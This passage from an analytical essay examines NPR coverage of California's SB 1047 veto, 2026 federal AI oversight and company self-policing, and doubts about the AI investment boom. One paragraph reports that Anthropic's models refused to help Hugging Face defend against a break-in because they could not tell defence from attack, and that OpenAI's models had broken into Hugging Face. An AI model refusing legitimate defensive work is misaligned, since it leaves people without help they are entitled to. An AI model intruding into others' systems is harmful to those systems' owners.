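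Other companies fit the pattern less well. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, supported the bill. Wiener amended it partly in response to Anthropic, and after the veto the company's co-founder Jack Clark called the final version imperfect but "a promising first step", KQED reported. By then Wiener had dropped a planned state oversight division and much of the attorney general's power to sue before a catastrophe. Gary Marcus, one of the sceptics in Allyn's LaMDA article, thought the result was mainly symbolic.

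Hinton, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and dozens of current and former AI company employees also wanted the governor to sign. Allyn's article quotes a letter from Hinton and the employees on "expanded access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure". It doesn't mention "Black Mirror" or remark on over-the-top language. The format and subject may partly explain the change. A written news story leaves less room for asides than a chat with a host, and weapons and hacking are easier to picture than an AI that seizes power. Still, this is the only one of the seven reports to give a severe warning in its writers' own terms, alongside a practical proposal for dealing with the danger.

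### Newsom's reasons and the companies' case

According to the article, Governor Gavin Newsom thought the bill could burden California's leading AI companies in a global race and focused too much on the biggest models. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) has a different emphasis. He does worry about curtailing innovation, but he mainly argues that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. A small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and the bill would apply strict rules to a large one even when it did something basic. He argues that the bill might therefore make the public feel safe when it wasn't.

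Newsom also agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted". Allyn's article leaves this out, which makes the governor sound closer to the industry than he was. But Newsom's argument that small models can be dangerous too supports extending the rules to them rather than vetoing the bill, and the veto left the large models uncovered as well.

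Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, gave KQED a simpler explanation for the veto. He said few people in Sacramento could judge how the bill would affect the industry, so a veto may have looked safer when many companies were calling the bill dangerous. If so, the companies' power came partly from being the ones who understood the technology.

The article ends by saying that lawmakers in Washington had not advanced "a single piece of federal legislation" on AI's harms. But a House committee had approved nine AI bills in the preceding weeks, though none was as broad as SB 1047 and all had uncertain prospects on the House floor.

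The companies had better arguments against the bill than the article had room for. Jason Kwon of OpenAI warned that it would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Few start-ups spend $100 million training a model, so the bill's main duties would have applied to almost none of them. But many build their products on larger companies' models, and they would have suffered too if the threat of penalties had made those companies release less.

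Conflicting state laws are also a fair worry. In NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), Republican congresswoman Kat Cammack says that companies can't really survive under 50 different frameworks. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a tech industry policy group, complains that state laws are becoming a muddled national standard. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, replies that states have acted because Congress "fiddled under the influence of big tech lobbyists". The companies' argument would be much stronger if Congress had a federal law ready to replace the state ones.

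Rules can also backfire. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, then allowed it back two weeks later with a new safeguard that sometimes blocks harmless requests. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that summer, Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models to help defend it. They refused because they couldn't distinguish analysing an attack from launching one, so Hugging Face used a Chinese model instead. The security executive Alex Stamos, quoted by Michigan Public, blamed White House restrictions. He suggested that AI companies investigate incidents together and agree on safety standards before governments do.

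### After the veto

Exactly a year after rejecting SB 1047, Newsom signed another Wiener bill, SB 53. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It doesn't require audits or a shutdown capability, and it gives companies 15 days to report most incidents. It uses the same threshold as SB 1047, 10²⁶ operations, which suggests that Newsom would accept a rule based on size if the duties were lighter. Once the law took effect in January 2026, it was no longer fair to say that AI companies could do "whatever they want", even on safety.

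Federal policy changed less. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and this alarmed officials who had wanted minimal regulation. President Trump's executive order in June asked companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. The testing is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create compulsory licensing, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the cut the industry's "latest victory" in its efforts to avoid heavier oversight.

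In August, OpenAI slowed the development of its most advanced models to improve their safety protections, as NPR (2026) reported, and in late September it halted the rollout of a new one. A cynic would not have predicted these decisions. Delays put a company at a disadvantage against its competitors, so they are better evidence of sincerity than any signed statement, though OpenAI can reverse these decisions whenever it likes.

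On 29 September the heads of several leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump, who praised their "tremendous self-policing". They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". OpenAI had offered its critics a similar board committee in May 2024. Some of the other steps were things the companies already did or had promised, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, saw a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, including in safety. A colleague, Robin Jia, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the summer's break-ins.

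By this time it was harder to say that executives were asking for rules they didn't want. AI company leaders had asked the UN Security Council for controls that month, while Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology. But experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press, in a story summarised on PBS News' *OpenAI* page, that Anthropic and OpenAI also seemed to be trying to set the terms of their own oversight. That is a more precise version of Allyn's suspicion from 2023, and it could be true even if the executives were sincere. The same page lists a lawsuit claiming that leading AI companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down together, so even joint restraint may need Congress's permission.

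## Doubts about the AI investment boom

In November 2025 Allyn asked whether investment in AI had become a bubble, a period when investors pay far more for something than its future earnings can justify. He began with Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips used in AI data centres, and who had told investors that he saw "something very different" from a bubble. Allyn questioned the motives behind such statements, writing that the people who insist critics have it all wrong are those who gain most if the spending never slows.

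That is a good reason to check what Huang says, but it doesn't make him wrong. He has a lot to gain, but he also sees Nvidia's orders before almost anyone else. Some sceptics have money at stake too. The hedge-fund investor Michael Burry, who in Allyn's paraphrase complained of "fancy accounting tricks", was betting against Nvidia. Allyn reports the bet and Burry's mixed record, but doesn't apply the same test to him. Some insiders also acknowledge a problem. Altman agreed that investors were overexcited, and Google's Sundar Pichai saw "elements of irrationality", though both had a lot to lose by admitting it.

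The investor Ben Horowitz, however, looked at supply, demand and share prices relative to growth, and called the idea that there would be too little demand in five years "quite absurd". David Sacks, the White House adviser, thought the industry was in an "investment super-cycle" rather than at the start of a bust. The optimists' strongest argument is that data centres take years to build, so a company that waits for proof of demand will lose customers to one that doesn't.

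Five days later, Allyn gave radio listeners more of this case in *As AI companies continue to invest heavily, concerns about a bubble*. He said boosters compared AI to the early internet or the railways and thought the US needed the data centres to compete with China. Sacks had also warned that slowing down would risk a recession. An economy can come to depend on a bubble, so this risk isn't evidence against one, though it may be a reason to fear the end of the boom.

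### The sums

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were going to spend about $400 billion on AI in 2025, mostly on data centres. OpenAI had revenue of $20 billion a year and planned to spend $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, or almost nine times its revenue. Goldman Sachs analysts found that the biggest cloud companies had taken on $121 billion of debt in a year, more than 300% above their usual borrowing.

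Allyn also cites an analysis that found just 3% of people pay for AI. On the radio, he attributed it to Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. The figure doesn't measure how much money AI earns, since one corporate customer can be worth thousands of subscribers. Allyn mentions separate research showing that most firms weren't seeing chatbots affect their profits, which is more directly relevant to whether companies will keep paying.

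Allyn writes that every iPhone user on earth would have to pay more than $250 to cover the $400 billion. "That's not going to happen," said Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and research fellow at MIT. Those figures imply a little under 1.6 billion users, each paying about $21 a month for a year, roughly the price of a standard ChatGPT subscription. Someone who uses AI every day might reasonably pay that much, but there is no realistic prospect of everyone doing so when 3% are paying.

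The comparison shows that ordinary subscriptions couldn't cover the spending. It doesn't show that the investment will lose money, because businesses buy AI too, and Google and Meta can use it to sell more advertising. Data centres also last for more than a year. If the equipment lasted five years, the 2025 spending would come to about $50 per user per year, before electricity and profit. But if a company spent the same amount every year, by the fifth year it would be paying for five years' worth of equipment at once, and the annual cost would be back to $250 per user.

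### Meta's landlord and Nvidia's customers

Technology companies keep some of the debt off their own balance sheets by using special purpose vehicles, separate companies that exist to own a project and borrow for it. Allyn's example is a data centre in Louisiana, for which the investment firm Blue Owl Capital borrowed $27 billion. Meta owns 20% of the vehicle, rents the building and gets all its computing power. Meta's rent backs the loan, but the $27 billion isn't on its balance sheet. If the data centre shuts down, Meta must pay Blue Owl billions of dollars for the centre's value.

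Allyn says that Meta "essentially has a mortgage", but it is closer to a tenant who owns a fifth of the house and has promised to compensate the landlord if the house becomes unwanted. Either way, Meta keeps much of the risk. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had made such financial vehicles notorious. Companies weren't hiding them this time, he said, but he didn't think anyone should build the future on them.

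Luria feared that if demand for AI merely levelled off, there would soon be too many data centres and the debt would be "worthless". That word is too strong for the Louisiana deal, because the lenders have a claim on rent from one of the world's richest companies. The risk is more serious when the tenant is a young company that loses money.

Under a $100 billion deal, Nvidia would invest in OpenAI, which would build data centres and fill them with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia would therefore be paying for some of its own sales, and a rise in chip orders would no longer prove that anyone else wanted more AI. Kedrosky said suppliers often do this on a small scale, but that it was unusual at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

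Such a deal can work if OpenAI's customers pay enough to use the chips. If they don't, Nvidia loses both a customer and its investment. Nvidia had also promised to buy any unused capacity until 2032 at CoreWeave, a data-centre company it partly owns. That guarantee could make CoreWeave's buildings appear full even after demand had weakened. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist at MIT, feared deals like these would "reveal a house of cards". He expected useful AI within ten years but thought much of what the industry said was exaggerated.

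### Had AI stopped improving?

Kedrosky thought AI was very useful but said its improvement had "more or less ground to a halt". Allyn quoted no AI researcher on this point. He told radio listeners that, according to Kedrosky, the technology had "basically plateaued".

The claim had some basis. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had told Reuters in 2024 that gains from training models on ever more unlabelled text had levelled off. But by then companies were also improving models by training them through trial and error, giving them longer to reason, and building software that let them act as agents. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that all these methods, including training on more text, had kept working.

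Todd, a writer who had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, scored his own forecasts and other people's. He had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025, about a month after Kedrosky's remark, and 94% by September 2026. He had also forecast that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but they scored 53% by the end of 2025. Todd has an interest in showing that critics of his original article were wrong, but these two forecasts were his own, and both were much too low.

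AI was also doing new mathematics by then. Todd reports that in September 2026 it appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Formal validation could take several years, but by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of that kind.

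AI also got better at forecasting real events, so its progress wasn't limited to mathematics, where a model can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters. The bots trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by a statistically insignificant 0.26 that summer. These results don't look like a plateau, although some of the improvement may have come before Kedrosky spoke.

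Kedrosky was wrong by a wide margin. After the LaMDA affair, Allyn had good reason to distrust boasts about AI, but here he relayed a sceptic's exaggeration.

### Will the spending pay off?

AI investors could lose money even if the models keep improving. In Allyn's article, Luria used the example of fibre-optic cable. The internet grew much as its enthusiasts had hoped, but many investors in cable still lost heavily because they had borrowed to build for customers who hadn't arrived yet.

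AI could also pay off without getting any better. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, made this point in an interview that 冯 reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026). He said that perhaps 10% of firms had worked out how to get large productivity gains from AI, while most had barely started and others were losing productivity as their staff learned to use it. He thought firms would have a lot to gain from existing AI even if models stopped improving.

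Revenue has grown faster than the sceptics suggested. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026. (Annualised revenue is what a company would take in over a year at its current rate.) The two companies had reached $100 billion by July, according to Todd. Burry's claim in 2025 that "true end demand is ridiculously small" now looks wrong. Even so, Todd's forecast of $225 billion by the end of the year may prove too high, and high revenue doesn't mean the companies are profitable.

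Spending has grown quickly too. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, put the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at over $400 billion in 2025 and a projected $800 billion or more in 2026. The 2026 total would exceed the companies' cash from operations for the first time. He estimated that the whole American buildout would need $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, a bigger share of the economy than the canals, railways or highways took.

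Huang was still optimistic in October 2026, saying that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs about $50 billion and can bring in $40 billion a year. At that rate, it would repay its cost in 15 months if running it were free. The investment newsletter *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared this with builders' contracts. Customers paid about $40 billion per gigawatt per year, but only on contracts of three to six months. Five-year contracts brought in roughly $10 billion to $19 billion a year, while construction alone cost $9 billion to $11 billion a year when spread over the same period. Huang's figure is good evidence that computing power is scarce now, but an investor needs to know what it will rent for in 2030, and customers who commit for that long are paying much less.

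The financial worries in Allyn's article have held up far better than the technical one. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve published its findings on how companies were paying for data centres. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reported that AI-related borrowing had passed $680 billion by October, about five times the total for 2023. Seven large companies also had more than $3 trillion of future leases, purchase commitments and guarantees that don't count as debt. The Fed warns against comparing that sum directly with debt. It is a maximum, spread over many years, and much of it would pay for computing power the companies intend to use.

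The Fed also described the circular deals that worried Kedrosky. Chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of chips that smaller companies buy on credit, and may also own shares in those companies, according to *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese-language summary (樊, 2026). A downturn could therefore cost the chipmakers much more than their balance sheets show.

Lenders have noticed the risks. Moltzen (2026), in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*, calculated from company filings that four companies borrowed $50 billion plus €15 billion in eight days that autumn. Microsoft is paying 6.15% interest on bonds due in 2046, and Oracle is paying 8.65%. In July 2024, a buyer of insurance against default on $10 million of Oracle's debt received about $260,000 up front. By the end of November 2026, a buyer instead had to pay about $1 million.

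These doubts don't mean that the largest companies are close to failing. Brill (2026) reports in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that their debts have risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, but their yearly earnings have risen by $323 billion. He expects their cash flow to be worst in 2027 and positive again by 2029. Brill manages bond portfolios that may hold this debt, so Allyn's question about motive applies to him too. His measure of earnings also leaves out depreciation, the falling value of equipment as it ages, which is a large cost for companies that spend billions on chips.

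The returns for the economy as a whole are still small. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that AI use was growing rapidly but that most firms used it little or not at all, and that its effect on productivity appeared small so far. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

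Furman also used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how much the boom had added to the economy. Data-centre construction had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. The effect is modest because the US imports most of the equipment. These figures measure the demand that the spending creates, so they help to test Sacks's warning about a recession, but they don't measure whether investors will get their money back. The warning had looked plausible a year earlier, when Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that technology investment had accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. Without that investment, though, he thought that other sectors might have made up about half of the lost growth.

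Furman now estimates that if the boom ended and the gains in AI shares vanished, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the next, "nothing resembling a recession". He cautions that this estimate comes from only one model, which treats a bust as roughly a boom in reverse. Hidden debts could make the fall worse. Lichtenberg reported that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers and related borrowers. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that a sell-off could be worse when "it is hard to know where risk resides".
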